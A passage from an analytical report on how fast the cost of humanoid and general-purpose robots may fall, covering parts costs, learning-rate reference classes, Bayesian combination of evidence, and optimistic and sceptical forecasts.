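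Projections often combine robots of different sizes as well. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, forecasts 2035 prices of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced humanoid weighing 65 to 80 kilograms and $8,000 to $10,000 for an entry-level one that weighs half as much and does a limited range of tasks. At those prices, if the industry moved from selling only advanced humanoids to selling mostly entry-level ones, its average price would fall by more than half.

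Starting prices also exclude features that many customers pay for. Gasgoo reports that universities and research institutes buy most of Unitree's humanoids. They often want versions with programmable computers, better sensors or hands, which helps explain why Unitree's average sale in 2025 brought in about twice the G1's starting price, even though the far cheaper R1 was already available. Research robots also don't need to be as reliable as robots that work full shifts, because researchers can repair them between experiments.

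Some robot makers' prices do not cover their total costs. The Unitree prospectus compares the company with UBTECH, which lost about 84 yuan for every 100 yuan of revenue in 2024, and with the robot-arm maker Dobot, which lost about 26. Both sell many products besides humanoids and spend heavily on research, so they may not be selling any particular robot below its production cost. Still, current prices may not last once investors want a profit. Unitree has been profitable, but its research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was three and a half times that of a year earlier.

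Public money also makes the cost record harder to interpret. Chinese regulators have been slowing stock market listings by humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue tied to state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, Reuters reports in The Standard. When a local government pays for a robot exhibition centre, its order adds to cumulative production and lets makers spread their costs, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary business would pay.

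Robots with low purchase prices can also have high running costs. Roland Berger estimates that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use. An owner who replaces both hands every year for five years buys five pairs for one robot.

Analysts' projections also imply a learning rate, though they are a poor substitute for a longer record. The consultancy IDTechEx projects that the average humanoid price will fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Another firm, IDC, projects that shipments will grow about 95 percent a year and exceed 510,000 humanoids in 2030, according to Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ* (2026). At that pace, makers would have built about a million by the end of 2030. Together, the two projections imply a learning rate of about 11 percent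 if makers had built 1,000 humanoids by the end of 2024, or 13 percent if they had built 3,000. That is close to the rate from Unitree's prices, though IDTechEx may have relied on the same prices.

Shipment projections deserve particular caution. In June 2026, ECNS reported a forecast by the data firm GGII that China would produce more than 100,000 humanoids that year. Makers had shipped 38,000 worldwide by the end of September, so they would have to ship more than 60,000 in three months to reach the forecast.

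### What the cheap machines can do

A cheaper robot counts as a fall in cost only if it does the same work. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how reliably, how fast and in how many settings the best robot could do each of 14 tasks. They considered robots of every shape but excluded machines that follow a script or have a human operator.

Robots were in full commercial use for only two of the 14 tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. They were in limited use for two more, delivering food and carrying people through buildings. All four tasks relied on specialised machines, such as Amazon's fixed Vulcan arm and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, rather than on humanoids. Stretch, which unloads boxes, has an estimated price of $300,000 to $500,000.

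The other ten tasks were still in the laboratory. They included cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, cooking, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom and assembling furniture, which are the jobs people most want a household robot to do.

The cheapest humanoids performed worst. The company MindOn showed a G1 watering plants, but it spilled water on the floor and sometimes poured it on the leaves. 1X also showed its $20,000 NEO watering plants, apparently with a person controlling it. Figure's $130,000 robot did more. It sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, but at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, and it folded towels at about a fifth of a person's speed.

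Robots trained for a narrow job did better. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60 percent of human speed and with a 99.4 percent success rate. Physical Intelligence, which builds software for robot arms, reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Its robots could also fold unfamiliar clothes in a home they had not trained in, which Rivière and Denain consider the more important ability. Most of the other robots had been demonstrated only in the places where they learned their tasks.

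Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large consumer market at around $20,000. Several humanoids already cost less than that, so the machine's price is no longer the main obstacle to household use. Halving the G1's price again would do little to make it useful for chores.

Sales patterns in late 2026 fit this assessment. Vedomosti reports that Counterpoint attributes most of the year's growth to service work in shops, amusement parks and public transport, while factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots greeting and guiding visitors at China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Exceptions include a project by Galbot and the delivery company Meituan that has moved from a trial to daily use in pharmacies.

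Improving what robots can do could lower the cost of their work much faster than cheaper manufacturing would. Suppose a $20,000 robot runs for 10,000 hours at a quarter of human speed. It does as much work as a person would in 2,500 hours, so each of those hours costs $8 before electricity and repairs. A software update that doubled the robot's speed would cut that to $4. Achieving the same cut by lowering the robot's price would take more than three doublings of cumulative production at a 20 percent learning rate. If a person has to stand by to rescue the robot, the owner also pays that person's wages, which would make either saving small by comparison.

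## The parts of a robot and how fast each gets cheaper

Many of a humanoid robot's parts have much longer cost records than the robot itself. A forecaster can take the robot's bill of materials, which lists each part and its cost, estimate how fast each part gets cheaper, and add up the projected costs.

### What the parts cost

Actuators, the modules that move a robot's joints, are usually the most expensive part. An electric actuator contains a motor, a gear or screw that trades speed for force, and electronics that control its position. A rotary actuator turns a joint directly, while a linear actuator moves a rod in and out.

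The most useful bill of materials, in Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025), specifies the robot it covers, a humanoid with 16 rotary and 14 linear actuators, hands with six independent movements each, one depth camera and one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It put the total at about $35,000 by the end of 2025, with mostly Chinese parts. The Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts a total below $17,000 by 2030 and gives each part's share of the cost in that year. The table compares those shares with the ranges for current robots in McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

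| Part | Bank of America, 2030 | Cost if the total is $17,000 | McKinsey, current robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 51% (27% linear, 24% rotary) | $8,700 | 40–60% |
| Hands | 19% | $3,200 | Mostly counted under actuators and sensors |
| Computer and control | 10% | $1,700 | 10–15% |
| Sensors | 4% | $700 | 10–20% |
| Battery | 4% | $700 | 5–10% |
| Structure | No separate figure | | 5–10% |
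| Other parts | 12% | $2,000 | 10–15% |

These are analysts' estimates, not a manufacturer's accounts, and other analysts disagree. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) ranks hands as the most expensive part. It uses European prices for small orders, at which the most sophisticated hands cost more than $70,000. Roland Berger projects that the parts of a full-size humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 (36 percent) for actuators and $1,400 (13 percent) for hands.

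The type of robot explains some of the disagreement. *BOM Costs*, a page by the British robot maker Humanoid, cites estimates by the research firm Interact Analysis that actuators account for just over 30 percent of the parts cost in highly equipped humanoids and more than 50 percent in simpler ones without dexterous hands. Actuator quality also matters. Bezold and colleagues report that good actuators can cost ten times as much as the cheapest ones, which are good enough for a demonstration robot but not for real work.

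Estimates of the total cost differ even more than the shares. McKinsey puts the parts of a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Unitree's humanoids cost only about $9,000 each to produce on average in 2025, probably because most of them were small. In August 2026 the Shenzhen company ENGINEAI claimed that a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan ($14,700), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). That would be below the cost Bank of America expects in 2030, but ENGINEAI has a commercial interest in the claim.

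Most of these figures leave out assembly. In Roland Berger's optimistic forecast for 2035, the industry spends $223 billion on parts and $113 billion, about a third of the combined total, on assembly, overheads and other supply-chain costs.

Wheeled robots with arms avoid the cost of legs, but their prices vary just as widely. *Nori A3* (2026) compares seven of them, with parts costing from $660 for a hobbyist design to $32,000 for Mobile ALOHA, a research robot. The Nori A3 robot sells for $1,688. Its strongest joints can hold about 9 newton-metres, whereas the hip motors of Arcadian, a one-metre humanoid from the University of Michigan, peak at 40 newton-metres. Much of the difference in price between robots therefore reflects what they can lift rather than how much their makers have learned.

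### Parts that other industries already make

Lithium-ion cells have a learning rate of 20 percent and the best cost record of any robot part. Factories now make more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, mostly for cars. A million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 2 gigawatt-hours, less than a day's output, so robot sales will hardly affect the price of cells. Cheaper cells will also barely lower the price of a robot, because the battery is a small part of the total.

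Robots may eventually need a different kind of battery. Bezold and colleagues say that current humanoids run for two to four hours per charge, too short for a factory shift, and they consider solid-state cells the most promising replacement. Few factories make those cells yet, so a robot that needed them would have a high-priced battery without the savings from three decades of lithium-ion production.

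Hard disk drives alone have used several billion small brushless electric motors, and drones, electric bicycles and appliances have used many more. Making disk motors teaches manufacturers little about making a robot's hip motor, so one billion is a reasonable guess for the total past output relevant to robot motors.

There is no well-established learning rate for robot motors. Ten percent is a reasonable assumption, since it is the recorded rate for air conditioners, which also consist mostly of metal and motors. Copper, steel and magnets make up much of a motor's cost, and their prices can rise. McKinsey reports that China does about 90 percent of the world's magnet processing and refining, and that its new export licensing rules have already unsettled supply.

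Computer chips get cheaper much faster than motors, but robot makers tend to buy more computing power instead of spending less. For example, many humanoids use Nvidia's Jetson boards. The AGX Orin developer kit launched at $1,999 in 2022, and its successor, the AGX Thor, launched at $3,499 in 2025 with about 7.5 times the AI computing power. The cost of a given amount of AI computing power fell by more than three-quarters, but a robot maker who moved to the newer kit paid 75 percent more.

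The phone and car markets have driven down the cost of cameras, motion sensors and lidar, but force and touch sensors have no such market behind them. Velodyne's rooftop lidars for research cars sold for about $75,000 in the late 2000s, and in late 2024 the Chinese company Hesai announced a smaller car lidar for under $200. McKinsey notes that the six-axis force sensors used in wrists need careful calibration, little of which is automated, and that most touch sensors are made by scattered start-ups and research groups with no agreed design. Roland Berger estimates that a robot hand needs more than 100 sensors to match human touch.

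The robot's frame is mostly aluminium or steel, which are old products whose cumulative production doubles slowly. Lafond and colleagues' learning rate for aluminium was 13 percent, but at current output the next doubling would take about two decades. Robot makers can save more by changing how they shape the metal than by waiting for it to get cheaper. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) describes the Michigan humanoid, which the team built for about $6,800 by setting flat aluminium plates inside 3D-printed plastic shells. This avoids the expensive machining of solid metal, and in a simulation the plates made the shin 8.3 times as stiff as plastic alone. Much of an industry's learning comes from redesigns like this, which make a part cheaper even when the price of its material doesn't fall.

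### Gears, screws and hands

Precision gears, roller screws and hands have the weakest cost records, and together they probably account for more than 40 percent of Bank of America's total.

Many humanoid joints use strain-wave gears, in which a flexible toothed ring turns inside a rigid one. These gears have almost no play, but the flexible ring wears out under heavy loads. Making them requires high-precision grinding machines from a few European and Japanese companies. McKinsey expects demand for the gears to outgrow supply as humanoid production rises, since new capacity takes a long time to qualify.

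Most of the production record for precision gears comes from industrial arms. If each of the 7.2 million arms installed by 2024 had five precision gears, makers have built about 36 million. Public data on their prices are scarce. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells market reports, says Chinese suppliers have taken 42 percent of the strain-wave gear market, with costs 30 to 70 percent below their competitors'. A robot maker that switches to a supplier at half the price saves as much as it would from six or seven doublings of cumulative production at a 10 percent learning rate, but it can make that switch only once.

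A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push using threaded rollers around a central shaft. Aircraft and heavy machine tools use these screws in small numbers, and there is no good record of their price over time. One guess is that a million suitable screws have been made so far.

The evidence on hands shows a trend in prices but not in production costs. Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that competition has halved hand prices, while the prices of high-precision parts have been harder to cut. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, reports that hand suppliers are earning good profits while much of the robot industry loses money. The suppliers' margins leave room for further price cuts without any learning, as Unitree's margins did for its humanoids.

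The best current hands cost more than $70,000, and Roland Berger forecasts $1,400. At a 20 percent learning rate, that drop would take 17 or 18 doublings of cumulative production, or about 185,000 times as many hands as companies have made so far. Roland Berger is therefore probably assuming a much simpler hand, a large saving from factory production, or both.

### Adding up the parts

Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, proposed treating a product as a sum of parts, each on its own learning curve:

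cost = c₁ × (y₁/s₁)^(−α₁) + c₂ × (y₂/s₂)^(−α₂) + …

For each part, c is its cost today, s is the number made so far for all uses, y is the number made by the later date, and α is its experience exponent. If a part's total production has not grown, y equals s and its cost stays at c.

Suppose the parts that make up 60 percent of a robot's cost get 20 percent cheaper each time their production doubles, the other parts get 5 percent cheaper, and the production of every part doubles whenever the production of robots does. After ten doublings, the first group costs 0.6 × 0.8^10 = 0.064 of the robot's original cost, and the second costs 0.4 × 0.95^10 = 0.239. The robot then costs 30 percent of what it did at the start, an average fall of 11 percent per doubling.

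| Doublings so far | Cost, as a share of the start | Slow parts' share of the cost | Fall over the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 14% |
| 3 | 65% | 53% | 12% |
| 5 | 51% | 61% | 11% |
| 10 | 30% | 79% | 8% |

The overall learning rate drops from 14 to 8 percent even though neither group of parts has a lower rate than before, as in the earlier example of customised work.

This slowdown is hard to see in real data. Ferioli and colleagues calculated costs for a product in which 60 percent of the initial cost fell by 19 percent with each doubling of production and the rest stayed constant. As production grew a thousandfold, a straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the total cost very well (R² = 0.95), with a learning rate of 7 percent.

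They also fitted two models to historical gas turbine prices. The first used a single 13 percent learning rate and had an R² of 0.95. In the second, 80 percent of the initial cost fell by 24 percent per doubling and the other 20 percent stayed fixed, which gave an R² of 0.97. These fits are too close to choose between the models, but their forecasts soon diverge. If both models start from the same price, a millionfold increase in production lowers it to about 6 percent of its starting value with the single rate and 20 percent with the two-part model.

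*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns against applying one part's learning rate to the whole product, such as using the rate for solar modules to forecast the cost of a complete solar system. Using the battery's 20 percent rate for a complete robot would be the same mistake.

### What a million robots would change

The example assumed that every part's production doubles along with the robot's. In practice, parts from other industries have already been produced in large numbers. A million robots with 30 motors each would add 30 million motors to a billion already made, an increase of 3 percent, or 0.04 of a doubling. At a 10 percent learning rate, this would make motors less than half a percent cheaper.

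Ferioli and colleagues consider how much of a part has already been made at least as important as its learning rate. They point out that building wind turbines adds very little to the total amount of steel ever made, so more turbines will not make steel much cheaper. Turbine blades have a much shorter production history and more room to improve.

The table applies this to the Bank of America shares, assuming that motors and electronics make up half the cost of each actuator and gears or screws the other half. Makers had built roughly 60,000 humanoids by September 2026, so building another million would double cumulative robot production about 4.1 times. The learning rates are assumptions, and the production totals are rough guesses, particularly for screws and hands.

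| Part, with number per robot | Share of parts cost | Made so far, all uses | Doublings from a million robots | Assumed learning rate | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint motors and electronics (30) | 26% | 1 billion | 0.04 | 10% | 99.6% |
| Precision gears (16) | 12% | 36 million | 0.5 | 10% | 95% |
| Roller screws (14) | 13% | 1 million | 3.9 | 10% | 66% |
| Hands (2) | 19% | 100,000 | 4.4 | 15% | 49% |
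| All other parts | 30% | Very large | Near zero | Any | 100% |

The total parts cost falls by about 15 percent, or only 4 percent for each doubling of robot production. Screws and hands provide almost all of the saving, because they are new enough that demand from robot makers can multiply their production many times. A part with a low historical learning rate can therefore save more than a part with a high one.

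The learning rate for the whole robot depends heavily on whether its joints count as a new product. McKinsey says that humanoid motors, magnets and bearings overlap with those in electric cars, which supports including the large base of past production. But it also says that leading robot makers design their own actuators because no supplier sells a standard one. If production of all the joint parts is counted only from the first robots, and their cost falls by 10 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, the rate for the whole robot rises from 4 to about 7.5 percent.

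Progress in other industries would raise the 4 percent rate further. If the million robots take four years to build, and motors, chips and other standard parts get 5 percent cheaper each year regardless, the rate becomes about 7 percent. Including assembly also raises the rate, because a factory's assembly experience, unlike experience with standard parts, starts with its robots. If assembly and overheads are a third of the total cost and fall by 20 percent per doubling, which was Hirschmann's figure for mostly manual work, the 4 percent rate becomes about 8 percent.

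Bank of America's forecasts imply something similar. Based on its shipment figures, cumulative production would grow from 23,000 humanoids at the end of 2025 to 2.9 million at the end of 2030, which is seven doublings. Over the same period, it expects the cost of parts for one humanoid to fall from $35,000 to $17,000, or about 10 percent per doubling.

Adding up cost forecasts for separate parts can also underestimate learning in the whole system. Ferioli and colleagues cite wind power studies with average learning rates of 7 percent for making turbines, 9 percent for turbines including installation and 13 percent for the electricity they produce. A more expensive blade can lower the cost of electricity by catching more wind. Similarly, a lighter but more expensive robot hand could let the maker use smaller motors in the elbow and shoulder.

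Makers can also remove an expensive part or replace it with a cheaper one. Bank of America's 2025 report says that some humanoids may use only rotary actuators, which would eliminate the roller screws. It says that some may also replace the strain-wave gears in their legs with cheaper planetary gears, in which small gears circle a central one. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a 16-kilogram humanoid with 3D-printed gearboxes in its leg and arm joints, but printed gears may not last in a heavier machine that works all day.

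### How robots rate on the predictors of fast learning

The earlier evidence linked fast learning to small units, little customisation and parts that engineers can change separately. It also linked fast learning to heavy use of software when the measure is the cost of work done. The ratings below are judgements, and engineers disagree about most of them.

| Predictor | Rating for general-purpose robots | Likely effect on the learning rate |
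|---|---|---|
| Interdependence of parts | High | Lowers it |
| Unit size | Small | Raises it |
| Customisation | Low for the machine, medium for its use | Uncertain |
| Software content | High | Raises it for cost per task, little effect on manufacturing cost |

A robot's parts are highly interdependent, mainly because the robot has to carry its own weight. *Nori A3* explains that extra mass at the wrist loads every joint between it and the body, so a heavier hand can require a stronger elbow and shoulder. In a walking robot, the legs, battery and frame have to handle that weight too. Bezold and colleagues say that heat and limited space also constrain the design, and that no standard design has emerged.

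Some engineers think standard joint modules can solve much of this problem. Shen and colleagues built Arcadian's 19 joints from four models of off-the-shelf actuator, and the Nori A3's three grades of motor share the same wiring and control software. McKinsey expects frames, batteries and computers to become standard modules over the next decade, and high-performance actuators and force sensors to follow more slowly. Actuators are the largest cost, so by the bottleneck rule they would slow the fall in the whole robot's cost. Roland Berger reports a more optimistic industry consensus that hardware designs will start to settle around 2028 or 2029.

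Unit size is the least controversial rating. Even a full-size humanoid weighs no more than an adult, and a factory can build thousands of them a year. Each robot also contains dozens of actuators, so an actuator supplier gets many more production repetitions than the robot maker. Engineers disagree more about how small a useful robot can be. Shen and colleagues note that the smallest open-source humanoids are easy to handle but may not be able to reach tools on an ordinary workbench.

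Customisation is harder to rate. A maker can sell the same machine to a hotel and a warehouse if only the software differs, but Bezold and colleagues expect industrial use to begin with specialised robots for clearly defined jobs. Some makers already offer interchangeable limbs or a choice of legs and wheels. China alone has more than 100 humanoid developers, and as long as they use different designs, each has only a fraction of the industry's production experience.

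Trade rules may divide that experience further. Roland Berger says that American restrictions could exclude Chinese suppliers from 13 critical components, and that such controls make critical parts two to three times as expensive. A factory in Texas might then gain little from the millions of gears and motors that Chinese factories have made.

The software rating is high by definition, since a general-purpose robot takes on new jobs through software. Engineers disagree about whether software is what robots lack most. Roland Berger estimates that software and the wider industry around robots are three to five years behind the hardware, and that the main problem is a shortage of training data. Bezold and colleagues argue that hardware largely determines whether humanoids will be reliable and cheap enough, and their tests found joints that wore out, overheated and lost precision.

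Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and a critic of current humanoids (Fortune, 2026), argued in a 2025 essay that robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos contain no information about touch. If he is right, useful robots will need hands with many more sensors, and one of the parts with the weakest cost records will make up a larger share of the robot's cost.

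## A prior for the learning rate of general-purpose robots

The evidence supports a prior learning rate of about 16 percent for general-purpose robots. The limited cost data on humanoids lowers the estimate to about 14 percent, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 7 and 20 percent. These figures apply to the cost of making a robot with fixed abilities. The cost of the work it does could fall faster or more slowly.

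### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster could compare robots with all technologies, with mass-produced durable goods, or with complex electromechanical products such as cars and aircraft.

The class of all technologies has the most data. Median learning rates in the published collections range from 16 to 34 percent, and 20 percent is a fair central value after allowing for the way the Santa Fe database counts early production. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) also uses 20 percent for robots, as a middle value between 5 and 40 percent. The weakness of this class is that polyester and nuclear reactors count equally as evidence about robots.

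Durable goods, such as appliances and lamps, resemble robots more closely because factories make them in large numbers for homes and businesses. The best available figure is Weiss and colleagues' average learning rate of 18 percent, plus or minus 9 points. Black-and-white televisions fall within that range, at 23 percent over 21 years of data in Lafond and colleagues.

The evidence is thinnest for complex electromechanical products. The learning rates described so far are 14 percent for the Model T, 5 percent for wind turbines, 7 percent for American military products in the Second World War, and about 20 percent for industrial robot arms and for early aircraft. They average 13 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The aircraft figure is probably too high, because it mostly measures labour hours and because Lafond and colleagues think the classic 20 percent estimates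 almost certainly reflect a biased sample.

| Reference class | Central learning rate | Range for about two-thirds of products | Cost of a $50,000 robot after ten doublings, at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 20% | 11–29% | $5,400 |
| Mass-produced durable goods | 18% | 9–27% | $6,900 |
| Complex electromechanical products | 13% | 6–20% | $12,400 |

The range for all technologies assumes the same 9-point spread that Weiss and colleagues found for durable goods.

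The choice of class can more than double the forecast cost, and robots fit neither of the two narrower classes well. They are as small as household appliances, but their parts depend on one another as much as a car's do. Factory space gives a rough indication of which they resemble more. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that Agility Robotics' humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. If so, a humanoid takes about as much factory space as a car, which weighs almost 20 times as much. The estimate depends on Agility's production target, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40 percent to be cautious, and the factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

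### Adjusting for size and complexity

Unit size and design complexity each account for roughly a third of the variation in learning rates in the studies described earlier, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. If learning rates have a standard deviation of 9 points, a technology one standard deviation smaller than average should have a learning rate about 5 points higher (0.57 × 9), and one that is one standard deviation more complex should have a rate about 5 points lower.

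Robots are unusually small and complex compared with all technologies. The adjustments for size and complexity roughly cancel, so the rate stays at about 20 percent.

The learning rate for durable goods already reflects their small size, so raising it because robots are small would count size twice. Robots are more complex than most durable goods, and if the difference is half a standard deviation, the rate falls by 2 to 3 points, to between 15 and 16 percent. The rate for complex electromechanical products needs an upward adjustment because robots are smaller than aircraft or wind turbines. A size difference of half a standard deviation raises it by about 2 points, to 15 percent.

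The two narrower classes therefore give almost the same learning rate after adjustment. Giving them most of the weight, and all technologies a small share, yields about 16 percent, or an experience exponent of 0.25. Customisation and software do not change this figure, because the robot itself needs little customisation and software mainly affects the cost per task.

Knowing a product's size or complexity reduces the spread only to about 7.5 points, and differences between the reference classes raise it to about 8 points, or 0.14 in the exponent. The prior for the exponent is therefore 0.25 ± 0.14 (one standard deviation), which gives about a two-thirds chance that the learning rate is between 7 and 24 percent.

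### Weighing early robot data against the prior

A forecaster can combine a prior with new data by giving each a weight that reflects how precise it is. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the weight. If the prior exponent is α₀ with standard deviation s₀, and the data give α₁ with standard deviation s₁, then

p₀ = 1/s₀² and p₁ = 1/s₁²

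combined exponent = (p₀ × α₀ + p₁ × α₁) / (p₀ + p₁)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(p₀ + p₁)

This is the standard formula for combining two independent estimates with bell-shaped errors.

To illustrate, suppose the prior exponent is 0.25 ± 0.12, and early sales data for a new robot give 0.50 ± 0.25, which is a learning rate of 29 percent. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the precisions. The prior has 1/0.12² = 69 and the data have 1/0.25² = 16.
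2. Take the weighted average: (69 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.50) / 85 = 0.30.
3. Find the new standard deviation: 1/√85 = 0.11.

The estimate rises from 16 to 19 percent per doubling. The rate estimated from the data was almost twice as high as the prior, but its uncertainty was twice as large, so it received only 19 percent of the weight.

The data on humanoids suggest a lower rate than the prior. Unitree's production cost per humanoid fell by 9 percent per doubling of all makers' combined output between 2024 and 2025, which gives an exponent of 0.14. Unitree's customers were switching to smaller models, so each year's average cost could easily differ by 25 percent from the cost of a comparable robot. Errors of that size over only 2.8 doublings produce a standard deviation of about 0.18 in the exponent. The choice of what to count as experience contributes about 0.08. Combining the two in quadrature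 gives a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Estimate | Exponent | Learning rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from past products | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 16% | 67% |
| Unitree's production costs, 2024 to 2025 | 0.14 ± 0.20 | 9% | 33% |
| Combined | 0.21 ± 0.11 | 14% | |

Using Unitree's prices instead of its costs would give a combined rate of about 16 percent. Adding the forecast built up from a robot's parts, which implied 4 to 10 percent, would give about 12 percent if that forecast's exponent were 0.12 ± 0.15. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on which robot evidence the forecaster uses.

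The formula gives too narrow a range if the forecaster uses the same evidence twice. The learning rates calculated earlier for Unitree's humanoids all use the same few cost figures, so treating them as separate measurements would make the data look far more precise than they are. For the same reason, the reference classes above leave out Unitree's robot dogs, which share components with its humanoids.

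The robot data will gain weight quickly if production keeps growing. After four more doublings, the same 25 percent errors in cost would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.075 in the exponent. The robot data would then have about three-quarters of the weight, if the forecaster had settled how to count experience. Until then, a single year of steep price cuts should barely change the estimate.

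### Robots as fast learners

RethinkX, a think tank known for forecasting rapid technological disruption, expects the cost of robots to fall as the costs of solar panels and batteries have. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) argues that robots will follow Wright's law and speed up the fall in cost by building other robots, mining materials and generating energy. RethinkX expects a robot to cost far less than $10,000 once robots do all the work of making them, and robot labour to cost less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045.

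Its evidence includes an unnamed manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. These figures match Unitree's. Unitree's 2023 average covers only five robots, and its price fell mainly because its profit margin shrank.

RethinkX also reports that, according to Goldman Sachs, the cost of making a humanoid fell by about 40 percent in 2025. However, Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) traces a fall of about 40 percent in the cost of materials to a Goldman forecast from January 2024, when companies had made very few humanoids. The learning rate depends on how much production grew over the same period. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, a 40 percent fall in cost over a year is a fall of 23 percent per doubling, about the same as for solar modules.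 Goldman's previous forecast of a 15 to 20 percent fall each year would be 8 to 11 percent per doubling.

The number of robots the industry must build to reach RethinkX's forecast of 10 cents an hour depends heavily on the learning rate. RethinkX assumes that a robot works 22 hours a day for five years, so each robot would have to cost about $4,000. If the cost starts at $50,000, the industry would need to build about 150 million robots at a 20 percent learning rate, but more than 6 billion at 14 percent.

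ARK Invest, whose funds buy shares in robotics companies, is the most optimistic. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) estimates a learning rate of roughly 50 percent for industrial arms. Korus criticises the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for expecting material costs to slow the decline, arguing that 3D printing could cut material use by up to 75 percent. BCG's forecast for 2025, about $24,000, was more than twice ARK's but below the IFR's average for 2024, although the three may not have counted the same robots. A 50 percent rate could not last, because it would soon push the price below the cost of materials.

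### Robots as cars

Other forecasters expect robots to end up costing about as much as cars, or somewhat less. *The Sub-$10 Hourly Wage*, by William Blair, an investment bank that also wants to interest clients in the industry, forecasts that humanoids will cost $20,000 to $30,000 each once companies make them at scale. At a 14 percent learning rate, the price would fall from $50,000 to $30,000 once companies had made 600,000 robots, and to $20,000 once they had made 4 million.

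Todd starts with a $100,000 robot and applies a 20 percent learning rate for ten doublings, which brings the cost to about $10,000, which he notes is roughly the cost of making a car. A humanoid uses only about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks its cost could eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain hard to make.

This comparison by weight is weak because a robot contains much more precision machinery per kilogram than a car. By Todd's figures, a car costs about $7 per kilogram and an 80-kilogram robot costs $12 to $25 per kilogram. Most of the cost of a robot's gears, roller screws and hands comes from machining and assembly, not metal. The robot's lower weight does show that its cost could fall for a long time before raw materials limited it.

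Similar design is a stronger argument for a car-like rate. Like a car, a robot is a mass-produced moving machine with many interdependent parts. The Model T's learning rate of 14 percent also equals the combined estimate above. This match is partly a coincidence, because the Model T was one standardised car in one period and its rate would not apply to every car maker.

### Reasons to expect slower learning

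Sceptics expect hands, safety requirements and support costs to keep robots expensive. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, technical complexity, energy efficiency, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to widespread use of humanoids.

Better hands would add more of the parts whose costs have fallen least. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators per hand. If other companies adopt equally complex hands, each robot could need three times as many precision reducers (gears). But they also note that warehouses and light manufacturing do not need full human dexterity, and that Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers by improving the software.

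Support costs may matter more than the cost of the machine. *Humanoid Robots*, an essay from Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, assumes that a humanoid costs $60,000 and lasts three years, or $20,000 a year. It adds two repairs a year at $2,000 each, including lost revenue. If the machine's cost fell by 14 percent per doubling and repairs stayed at $4,000 a year, the total annual cost, excluding supervision, would fall by an average of only 10 percent per doubling over ten doublings.

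Even if the cost of making a robot falls quickly, the cost of using one falls more slowly because of repairs and supervision. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore agree on a 14 percent learning rate for the machine and still disagree about whether a warehouse should buy it. Their only disagreement about manufacturing is over hands and safety equipment, which would raise the cost of each robot and could also make that cost fall more slowly.

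### Would AI raise the learning rate?

Some researchers expect AI to make the cost of robots fall much faster than the cost of earlier machines did. In this scenario, AI systems do the engineering and direct human workers, and robots later take over the physical work. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make production grow 2 to 10 times as fast as it has in the past. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles in size every week.

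*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly robots and factories could double their own number by building more of themselves. It puts the doubling time at about one year with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour. It then assumes that this time falls as cumulative production rises, as cost does under Wright's law. It estimates that production might have to grow between 10-fold and 100,000-fold to cut the doubling time tenfold, with 1,000-fold as the middle value. The table shows the learning rates these assumptions imply.

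| Growth in production needed to cut the doubling time tenfold | Exponent | Equivalent learning rate | Doubling time after production grows a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.00 | 50% | Less than a second |
| 1,000-fold | 0.33 | 21% | Several hours |
| 100,000-fold | 0.20 | 13% | Several days |

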